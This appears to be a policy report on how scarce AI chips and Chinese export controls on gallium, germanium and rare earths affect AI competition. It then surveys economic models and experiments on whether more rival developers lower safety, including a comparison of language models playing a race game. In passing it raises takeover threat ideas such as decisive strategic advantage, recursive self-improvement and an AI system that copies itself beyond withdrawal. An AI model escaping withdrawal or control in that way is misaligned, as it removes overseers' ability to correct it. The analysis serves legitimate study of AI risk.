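Scarce chips limit how fast anyone can pull ahead. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a developer can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share. OpenAI did so when it roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. But it already used about 11% of the world's working total at the end of 2025, so even taking over every other chip in the world would increase its computing power only about ninefold, and after that it could grow only as fast as factories made new chips.

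This limit applies only to hardware. A developer whose AI found much better algorithms could still quickly pull ahead of its rivals with the chips it had, unless testing those algorithms took too many chips. New chip designs can also improve performance by more than the figures for raw computing power indicate. In one recent year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

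Scarcity also favours companies that can pay for chips years in advance. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, and a new company anywhere would struggle to secure an order. This will probably leave fewer frontier developers, each with a secure supply. People who think rivalry is the danger would welcome that, but it would also bring the industry closer to the oligopoly that worries supporters of many rivals.

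Finally, scarcity gives governments a point at which to enforce rules. A few states together can control what ASML, TSMC and the memory companies sell, and to whom, whereas no state can inspect every programmer. Sales controls can't switch off chips that are already running, but this matters less when the stock of chips is growing quickly. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is always less than a year old. A country with 10% of the total that received no new chips for a year would fall to 4%.

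The November rule also requires suppliers to find out who uses large amounts of computing power abroad. A safety regulator would need much the same information to learn who was about to train an unusually powerful model. But the rule's licence requirement currently depends on nationality, so Chinese developers need a licence and American ones don't, regardless of how careful they are.

Using the same bottleneck for safety would require Chinese cooperation sooner or later. Huawei's 880,000 H100 equivalents a year are far fewer than Nvidia's 23 million, but Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A dangerous model might therefore not need the world's largest data centre. Each time Washington uses its control over chips to hold China back, Beijing has more reason to build a supply chain beyond the reach of foreign regulators and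 to use the chokepoints it controls, above all in minerals.

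## The competition for minerals

China's main answer to the American chip controls is its hold over the supply of some little-known metals. AI hardware contains so little of these metals that their price hardly affects the cost of a data centre, but a manufacturer that cannot get one of them may have to stop production.

### What AI hardware needs

The processor in an AI chip is mostly silicon. The metals that governments worry about are mainly in the equipment around the processor and in the machines that make it.

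Manufacturers combine gallium with nitrogen or arsenic to make semiconductors that outperform silicon at certain jobs. Gallium nitride wastes less electricity when a power supply converts voltage, and gallium arsenide can turn electricity into laser light, which carries data between computers. In *Gallium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), Schnebele (2026) estimates that integrated circuits account for 73% of the gallium used in the United States, and lasers, LEDs and other optical devices for another 26%.

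Germanium goes into the core of optical fibres, where it helps keep the light from escaping. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) lists fibre as the largest American use of the metal, ahead of infrared lenses. The signal still fades over long distances, and amplifiers containing erbium restore it without first converting it to electricity.

Erbium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals that are fairly common in the Earth's crust. Permanent magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value, according to Hindustan Times' *China's lead in critical minerals*. Data centres use these magnets in hard drives and cooling fans, and lithography machines use them in the motors that position the silicon. Another rare earth, yttrium, is used in ceramics that withstand heat and corrosive gases. These ceramics coat the blades of jet engines and of the gas turbines that power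 some data centres, and line the chambers where chipmakers etch circuits.

Data centres use far more copper than any of these metals, mostly to carry electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, expects them to need 512,000 tonnes in 2030, about 2% of global demand, according to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres could need up to 10% of today's gallium supply in 2030. That is a larger share than for copper but at most 90 tonnes, based on world production of 900 tonnes in 2025.

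### Why refining is the chokepoint

China's share of the rare-earth industry grows at each stage from mining to magnet production. China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025, or 69%, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026). It produced 85% of the world's refined rare earths that year, down from over 90% in 2023, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). It made 94% of the strongest type of rare-earth magnet in 2024. China is also the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals that the IEA tracks.

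China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium (new metal, not recycled scrap) in 2025, because few aluminium plants elsewhere have the equipment to recover it. Where gallium is found has little to do with China's share. The world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains over a million tonnes of gallium, more than a thousand years of current output. But mining bauxite for gallium alone would not be profitable. A tonne contains about 50 grams, so a refinery has to process at least 20 tonnes to get a kilogram of gallium, and American importers paid only about $580 per kilogram in 2025.

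Kazakhstan stopped making gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016, and Ukraine probably stopped in 2022. Schnebele estimates that idle plants outside China, Japan and Russia could still produce 100 tonnes a year, about five times what the United States uses. But China has idle plants too. It makes 900 tonnes a year and could make 1,600, so an owner who reopened a German plant would risk being undercut by cheap Chinese gallium.

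Rare earths are hard to refine because they are almost identical chemically. Refiners dissolve the ore in strong acid and then separate the metals, which can take hundreds of stages. Many ores also contain radioactive thorium and uranium. An American or Australian mine that ships its ore to China for refining provides no protection against a Chinese export ban.

The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* found that refineries outside the leading countries cost 20% to over 150% more to build, and about 50% more to run. Know-how is also scarce. Only one or two specialised suppliers make the equipment for ultra-high-purity gallium. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for a process that strengthens magnets, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

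Refining is becoming a problem even for copper. China had about 15% of the world's copper smelting capacity in 2005 and 50% in 2025. So many smelters compete for ore that the standard fee mines pay them fell to zero in 2026, according to the IEA. Smelters outside China ran at less than 70% of capacity in 2025. If they close, the supply of several rarer metals will also shrink, because smelters recover these metals from the same ores.

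### From licences to a truce

Gulf News' *How rare earths and 'critical minerals' have become a new geopolitical choke* describes how Japan experienced China's power over rare earths during a diplomatic dispute, long before the American chip controls. China first used its power over minerals in the conflict over chips in August 2023, when it required exporters of gallium and germanium to get a licence for each sale. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond. The ban also forbade other countries to pass these goods on to the United States. In February 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by adding controls on tungsten, indium and three other metals.

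In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China also began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium and the magnet metals dysprosium and terbium. In October it added five more, including erbium, and claimed authority over foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology. It also said it would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for advanced chips, or for AI research with possible military uses.

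This last rule, on supplies for advanced chips, is the closest China has come to targeting AI directly. It could affect AI chip factories anywhere, while a ban on selling gallium to the United States does little to stop those in Taiwan and South Korea.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules and the ban on sales to the United States for about a year. The April rules stayed in force, though China began to give selected exporters general licences. A separate ban on sales to the American military also stayed in force.

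During the truce China continued to restrict particular buyers. In February 2026 it put 20 Japanese organisations on its control list in a quarrel over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan (Silverado Policy Accelerator, 2026). In June it added ten American companies, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*. Two of them, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build a supply chain without China. In July it added 14 European organisations, including a French maker of indium phosphide, a material used in lasers for fibre-optic links.

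The truce came up for renewal in November 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reported the first extension on 9 November, and the October rules are now on hold until 10 January 2027. A week later, Washington restricted the renting of American chips abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. It could have retaliated without an announcement by letting its suspension of the gallium ban expire, but on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times presented this as goodwill in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

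The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* gives more practical reasons. Beijing wants to see how strictly Washington enforces the chip rule, and Xi wants calm abroad before a party congress in 2027. Trump had also just helped Jensen Huang, who favours selling chips to China, return as head of Nvidia.

The day after the extension, the United States announced a planned 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which could double if it finds China uncooperative, according to AP's *China and other US trading partners hit back*. Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in December, before either suspension runs out. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has kept its system of controls. It can bring back the ban in January without passing a new law.

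### What the cuts did to prices and factories

The ban on sales to the United States covered nearly all of 2025, so that year is a fair test of the ban. The figures below come from Schnebele and Tolcin. The gallium price is what American importers paid, and the germanium price is the European one.

| | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| US imports of gallium metal | 11 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Gallium price per kg | $439 | $580 |
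| US imports of germanium metal | 21 tonnes | 7 tonnes |
| US imports of germanium dioxide | 11 tonnes | 17 tonnes |
| Germanium metal price per kg | $1,991 | $4,100 |

American imports of gallium more than doubled in the year China banned its sale to the United States. Consumption barely changed and users' stocks did not grow, so it is unclear where the extra metal went. Much of it may still have been Chinese, since Investing News Network's *Gallium, Rare Earths in Focus as US Scrambles to Break China’s Grip* reported that some American buyers obtained supplies through third countries. However, imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter, so the figures for metal alone understate the ban's effect.

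Germanium was harder to replace. American imports of the metal fell by two thirds. Imports of the dioxide rose, but the two together still fell by a quarter. The price doubled. China's exports of germanium metal to all countries in the first nine months of the year fell from 36.7 tonnes in 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in 2025. The licences therefore reduced supply even to countries that were under no ban.

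Beijing has since tried to close the route through third countries. In July 2026 it began offering rewards to people who report smuggling or illegal resale, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026). A second ban on gallium might therefore work better than the first.

The rare-earth licences of April 2025 did more damage, and within weeks. Ford had to halt production at its Chicago plant for lack of magnets, according to HotNews.ro's *Telefoane, mașini sau baterii. Cum poate strangula China economiile occidentale*, and other carmakers in the United States and Europe cut output or briefly closed factories. The magnets in a car cost so little that the IEA calculates a tripling of rare-earth prices would make the car only 0.1% more expensive. But a carmaker cannot finish a car without magnets for its motors, whatever it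 is willing to pay.

Prices are still far higher outside China than inside. In mid-2026 Europeans were paying about five times the Chinese price for gallium, dysprosium and terbium, and almost three times for germanium. Yttrium rose even higher after China cut off supplies to Japan. According to SunSirs' *Supply Tightens for Heavy Rare Earths, Boosting Industry Pricing Power* (2026), the European price doubled within a week in February 2026 to $850 a kilogram. Yttrium metal exported from China had averaged $40 a kilogram the year before, though the two prices may be for different grades.

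The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October 2025 rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This figure counts all production that depends on the restricted materials, so it is an upper limit on losses. Manufacturers with some stock or a supplier elsewhere would lose only part of their output.

### Stockpiles, subsidies and lead times

Stockpiles are the quickest protection. American gallium users held 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025 and used 19 tonnes a year, enough for about nine weeks if supply stopped, or about four months if it halved. Larger reserves would be cheap. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials for all countries outside the dominant supplier would cost less than $900 million a year. But governments have to buy before a crisis. China's licences require a named end user for every shipment, which made it hard to rebuild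 gallium stocks abroad after 2023, according to the USGS's *Gallium* (2025).

New refineries take longer, and investors are wary because Chinese producers can undercut them. Governments have responded by taking on part of the risk. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. The Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's rare-earth oxide and promised that for ten years it would find buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory.

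Such price guarantees are expensive. In the IEA's example of a typical rare-earth refinery, a guarantee raises the annual return by 2.4 percentage points and costs the government about $18 million a year, while a cash grant raises it by 1.3 points for $3.5 million. Per dollar, the grant raises the return almost three times as much. But only the guarantee protects the owner if prices collapse, which could happen if a successful truce lets cheap Chinese metal back onto the market.

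The American company behind a gallium project at an aluminium refinery in Western Australia says it could supply up to 10% of the world's gallium, more than four times American consumption. The Pentagon is investing about $174 million in the project, and Japan is also backing it.

The United States, India, Japan and Australia, which together form the Quad, announced several mineral deals at a summit in Manila in November 2026. Their foreign ministers had said in May that they meant to raise up to $20 billion. Trump predicted in Manila that the United States would catch up with China on rare earths "within 10 months".

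He is almost certainly wrong. Mines that opened in the 2010s took an average of more than 16 years to go from discovery to first production. Refineries are faster to build, but David Merriman of the consultancy Project Blue told S&P Global that shortages of the heavier rare earths, including yttrium and dysprosium, would last through 2026 and 2027 while new suppliers got started. Even when a new supplier is ready, a weapons maker may need up to two years to test and approve its material, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons*. These delays will matter soon, because from 1 January the Pentagon will widen its own restrictions on buying Chinese minerals.

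The IEA expects China's share of rare-earth refining to fall to about 70% by 2035 if companies finish all their planned projects on time. Magnet production outside China lags further behind. Planned magnet factories there could use only a third of the rare earths that new mines outside China are likely to produce, so much of the rest might still go to Chinese magnet makers.

Manufacturers can also use less of a scarce metal. Silicon can replace gallium arsenide in some phone parts, and a special glass can replace germanium in infrared lenses. But the IEA finds few substitutes for germanium in high-performance fibre, and Johnston (2026) says in *Yttrium* that there is generally no direct replacement for yttrium in electronics. Factories already recycle gallium and germanium from their own waste, but nobody in the United States recovers gallium from discarded devices. The IEA expects the recycled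 share of the main energy minerals to rise from about 10% now to nearly 20% by 2040.

### Do AI owners fight over minerals?

AI developers do not at present compete directly for minerals. OpenAI, for example, rents computing power from a company that buys servers. The power supplies in those servers contain chips from a manufacturer that buys wafers from a firm that buys gallium. The competitors for the metal are states, refiners and makers of components. A mineral shortage would affect an AI developer through late deliveries or higher prices, and would be one of many causes of data centre delays.

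Gallium is also a tiny part of what data centres cost. The 90 tonnes they might need in 2030 would cost about $52 million at the 2025 American import price. Companies are spending almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide in 2026, about 19,000 times as much. A fivefold rise in the price of gallium would barely affect AI companies' costs. Their chip suppliers could outbid makers of LEDs and solar cells for whatever was available, so a shortage would affect cheaper products first.

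But this holds only if the metal goes to the highest bidder. An official who grants licences can refuse one at any price, as the carmakers found. A few kilograms of yttrium for the lining of an etching machine could matter more to AI than thousands of tonnes of copper. Materials needed in small quantities are easy to stockpile and smuggle, so a ban on them usually raises costs and causes delays before it stops anyone. A ban could still stop a factory if it outlasted the stockpiles and closed the smuggling routes.

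AI companies compete with everyone else for copper. The IEA projects that copper mines will fall 25% short of demand in 2035, though power grids and electric vehicles account for far more of that demand than data centres do. Copper makes up only 10 to 15% of the price of transformers and power cables, so even if copper doubled in price, a data centre could afford them more easily than a poor country's electricity company could. Critics of rivalry expect AI systems with their own budgets to bid against people, and the competition for copper is a mild early form of this.

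### Minerals against chips

According to Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), China can cut off materials at the start of the supply chain, while the United States and its allies can cut off advanced technology near the end. Carnegie thought each side could badly disrupt the other, and that China's advantage was strong but likely to weaken as its customers found other suppliers. It judged that the American controls could "delay, but not halt" China's progress in AI.

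In February 2025, Carnegie predicted that the bans then in force would not cause major disruption and that China would probably restrict rare earths next. Both predictions held up well. The rare-earth controls then gave Beijing more immediate leverage than chip controls have ever given Washington. They helped make the United States back down in the trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

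One reason is that mineral controls act faster than chip controls. A factory uses up its magnets in weeks, whereas a Chinese developer that can't buy new chips still has its old ones and falls behind gradually. Another is that mineral controls hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers, which have the support of far more voters and politicians than AI laboratories do. Mineral controls also cost China little. The United States imported only about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025, about a hundredth of the value of the memory chips Samsung rushed to sell to China in December 2024.

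Chip controls will probably last longer than mineral controls. A plant that needs $174 million of Pentagon money might supply a tenth of the world's gallium, and the IEA thinks about $60 billion over ten years would diversify the supply of magnet metals. That $60 billion is less than a tenth of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on data centres this year. China has spent heavily on its chip industry for years and still has no EUV lithography machine in commercial production. Its position in minerals depends largely on low costs and on others' reluctance to pay more, which weakens each time China cuts off supply.

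The United States needs the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate with its chip controls, while China can restrict minerals alone and has to worry mainly about resale. China also has to choose its targets carefully, because a mineral ban that stopped Taiwan's chip factories would leave Chinese manufacturers short of chips too. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this would hurt China's economy more than America's.

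Minerals give China limited protection against an American attempt to shut it out of AI, which makes a singleton slightly less likely. Fear of a mineral ban did not stop Washington from restricting rented chips in November 2026, though it may yet affect how strictly officials enforce the rule. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China shortly after the 2025 truce, but Huang had already been pressing for such sales, so minerals may not explain the approval.

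A ban would also be too slow to stop a developer that was pulling ahead quickly. It would affect chip production only after factories' stocks of materials ran down, and existing data centres would keep running. A ban could be a serious obstacle to a developer whose lead grew over several years, since more than half of the world's AI computing power is always less than a year old. But if recursive self-improvement turned a two-month lead into a decisive one, the developer would need only the chips it already had.

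## Whether more rivals means less safety

Supplies of chips and metals limit how fast AI developers can progress, but each developer decides how much of its compute to use for safety and how long to test a model before using it. In most economic models of this choice, more rivals means less safety, though the result depends on what the rivals know about one another and how dangerous they think the technology is.

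### The first model of the race

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar model to study a promise by developers to share extreme profits.

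The gap between the two best teams matters most. Suppose full safety precautions slow a team by one unit and remove all risk, while half as many slow it by half a unit and leave a 50% risk of disaster. A leading team that is 0.2 units ahead can give up 0.2 units of speed for safety, which leaves an 80% risk. If it gave up more, the second team could drop its own precautions and overtake it. If the two teams are level, neither can give up any speed for safety without risking falling behind.

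More teams make the race closer. If capabilities vary at random over a range one unit wide, the average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is 1/(n + 1). The average risk is then 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five.

These figures apply to teams that consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, an attitude Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity. If each team instead values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the leader in the example can maintain 0.4 units of safety, because the second team has less reason to take risks. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know one another's capabilities, because a team that learns it is in a close race cuts its precautions.

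The teams choose once and cannot react to one another. Later models relax these assumptions. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), the competitors' knowledge grows partly by chance, so the one that starts behind may catch up or take the lead.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens when more firms share the same total resources. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. Being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

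The more rivals a firm has, the more a given increase in speed raises its chance of finishing first, in proportional terms. Suppose that chance equals the firm's share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms becomes 10% faster, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative increase of about 5%. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10% to 10.9%, a relative increase of about 9%. Each firm in the ten-firm industry therefore moves more of its resources from safety to speed. Since the industry's total resources are fixed, the industry as a whole becomes faster and less safe.

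Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, but they all keep racing. Dziuda explained in an article by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 30%. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, but watching a rival win is worth −90. Every firm would prefer that nobody raced, but if the others are racing anyway, each would rather be the winner.

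*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, which it calls the "suicide region". It recommends making developers legally liable for unsafe deployment and argues that this would deter them even when the possible damage is existential.

The critical number of firms also determines whether limits on compute make AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make a catastrophe less likely. A chip shortage could therefore make a small industry less safe, even while slowing it down. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as favouring policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Nobody has measured the quantities that would show whether today's three to eight frontier developers are above or below the critical number.

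### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference each additional lab makes. Gan's model covers a takeoff that begins with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. More capability research shortens the takeoff but leaves safety researchers less time to learn how to make the stronger models safe.

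The danger is a hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 1% a month over a year gives an 11% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of every lab.

Slowing down reduces the total hazard in this model, but it also costs a lab money. With N labs, each refuses another month of delay unless the hazard that a month's delay by the whole industry would save is at least

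Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

The monthly discount rate, r, is the fraction of a payoff's value that a lab loses if the payoff arrives a month later. Π is the commercial prize for the winning lab, and B is what each surviving lab is worth without the prize. κ measures how much winning the prize depends on arriving early. Gan sets r at 0.25%, Π at three times B, and κ at 0.075 a month. At that value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by about 2.5.

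For example, with three labs, each begins with a one-in-three chance of the prize, and arriving a month earlier raises that chance by 0.075 × ⅓ × ⅔, or about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3B, so this gain is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of the 2B that each lab can expect. Receiving that value sooner adds 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%. But a lab that slows down alone saves only a third of the hazard that all three would save together. A month's delay by the whole industry would therefore have to save three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before one lab was willing to wait.

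The same calculation for different numbers of labs gives:

- two labs: 0.5% + 7.5% × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0% a month
- three labs: 0.75% + 7.5% × 2 × 3/6 = 8.3% a month
- four labs: 1.0% + 7.5% × 3 × 3/7 = 10.6% a month

Under a common rule that set the same pace for every lab, a month's delay would be worthwhile even if it saved only 0.25%. One of the labs wins the prize whatever the pace, so hurrying only brings the industry as a whole its payment sooner. The common rule in the table would maximise the labs' combined profits, without counting harm to anyone else.

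| | Hazard a month's delay must save | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In this model, most of the harm from rivalry is already present with three labs. A fifth lab would change nothing, because four labs would already be spending 95% of their compute on research, the most they can while reserving 5% for safety. Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common rule on pace for three labs lowers it by 69.

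### What the numbers depend on

The 75% in the row for three labs is an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 18-month takeoff, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that three racing labs would put half their compute into research, and chose κ to match. From these assumptions, the model calculates how the outcome changes with fewer labs, more labs or a common rule.

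If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, three labs insist on saving 1.7% a month rather than 8.3%. Rivalry still does harm, but a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, to 3.8%, rather than by 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the chance of catastrophe. If the assumed chance is below about 12%, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed research spending, because labs would go faster even without a prize to compete for.

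The 69-month takeoff also depends on the assumption that compute doubles every six months, whatever the labs do. Labs that spend 0.06% of their compute on research still finish in under six years because their compute grows almost 3,000-fold over that time. OpenAI's compute has recently grown that fast, but the world's has not. A government also might not accept such a long delay. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, it would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47%.

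The table also assumes that labs working at a given pace create the same total hazard whether there are two of them or four. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the required saving is 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Labs then spend most on research when there are three of them, and a fourth or fifth can make each one slow down. The overall risk still rises with every lab up to five, the largest number in Gan's calculations, because something can go wrong in more places.

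When a lab leaves this model, the remaining labs' compute stays the same, whereas a merged lab would have the chips of both and could use them to go faster. In Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' model, the pool of resources is fixed, so reducing the number of labs is closer to a merger. Fragmentation raises the risk in both models, so the result holds under either assumption.

The models differ more over what one careful lab can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm convincingly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds a limited effect. If one of three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller, the rivals might speed up in response to a modest slowdown.

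Complete openness could end the race without a rule. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, so faster research would not improve a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so the lab would have to weigh all the danger its work created against the benefit of being paid earlier. Gan shows that labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

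No real lab publishes everything. Companies release open models after a delay and keep much of their research private, so they still have a reason to race. Zuckerberg's proposal to release some models openly falls well short of full publication. Publishing everything would help foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, and anyone who wanted to misuse the results.

### When danger slows rivals down

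Rivals who fear the same disaster might hold back even if no rule requires it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and usually grows more likely the further the AI gets ahead of safety research.

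Whether the firms race depends on how the hazard compares with what they gain from speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety research improves its AI faster by 1 − g. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than this, both prefer to race, and no promise to hold back would last.

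A firm that races alone does better, and its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. If the hazard is higher than even this, racing forever is no longer the best response to a rival that also races forever, and the firms can keep each other to a safe pace. Between the two levels, either outcome is stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half of full speed, the two levels are 0.5 and 1. At 90% of full speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain and also reduces the danger directly.

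In the middle range of risk, a firm holds back because its rival would notice if it sped up, and would speed up too. This deterrent weakens if firms can hide their best models. If safety research moves at half of full speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months, it can gain three months' worth of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint breaks down once this delay is long enough. At low risk the firms race even if they can't hide their progress, and at high enough risk they can sustain restraint however long the delay.

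This seems to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. The difference is that in a race with a single decision, learning that a rival is close only gives a team reason to cut precautions. When firms can keep adjusting, they can also use what they learn to punish a rival that breaks an understanding.

Fudenberg and Koh's result is encouraging, but it assumes only two firms, both of which know how dangerous the technology is and how far safety research has come. Real developers disagree about both, and one that thinks the risk is low will race whatever the others believe. Each additional developer makes it more likely that at least one thinks the risk is low. Restraint may also fail if AI has already moved far beyond what safety research can handle, because the leader would have to wait too long for the research to catch up.

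*Strategic Preemption* reaches the opposite conclusion about very large shared dangers, arguing that firms will race even when the catastrophe would be existential. In its race, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that fall behind can keep earning money and catch up later. Whether danger restrains rivals therefore depends partly on whether a firm can survive coming second.

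### Releasing a model too early

Developers also compete over when to release a finished model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can either release immediately or test for one more period. Testing gives an imperfect indication of whether the model is safe, while releasing it shows everyone whether it is. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market.

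If the danger is modest, both firms may release too early for fear of losing customers. If it is somewhat greater, each may hold back, hoping the other will release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Releasing sooner would then raise their combined profits. When the danger is high enough, neither firm releases early, which is also what they would do if they were cooperating. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivalry does the most harm when the danger is real but not overwhelming.

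A premature release is more likely when developers use similar technology. Releasing first takes customers from a rival only if the rival's model is also safe enough to stay on the market. If two models each have a 90% chance of being safe and these chances are independent, both are safe 81% of the time. If the models share every flaw, both are safe 90% of the time, so there is more often a rival to beat. Having many developers use the same methods could therefore increase the pressure to hurry while providing little protection against shared mistakes.

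In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI after one period and prevent further harm. That assumption fits a faulty chatbot better than a system that has copied itself elsewhere. The advantage of releasing first may also be smaller than Choi and colleagues suppose. They base it partly on customer data, which Goldstein and Salib think matters less than it used to.

### People and language models in the same race

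Most of the experimental evidence comes from a simple game. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers can follow safety procedures, which take time and money, or skip them and risk a setback. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this game online.

In each round, each player chooses Safe, which moves them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earns more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for Safe. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the players split them if they are tied. A winner may then lose everything. The probability of this is the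 share of rounds in which they played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Even at the highest risk, a small lead is very tempting. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player has a 10% chance of losing the prize but otherwise wins all of it, and can expect about 99 points, while the other gets 8.6. But if both play Unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 7.

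In a planned comparison, Domingos and Han found no clear difference in how people played at 60% and 90% risk. This is surprising because the theory behind the game predicts that Unsafe choices would fall sharply, from 98% to 2% in one version. People seem to have responded more to each other than to the level of risk. They played Unsafe more often when they were behind and when their opponent had just done so, and their own first move also mattered. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the planned comparison.

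Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% to 83%:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models | 73–83% |

People also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of most models did. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. If a company relied on a model for strategic advice, its choice of model might therefore largely determine how it raced.

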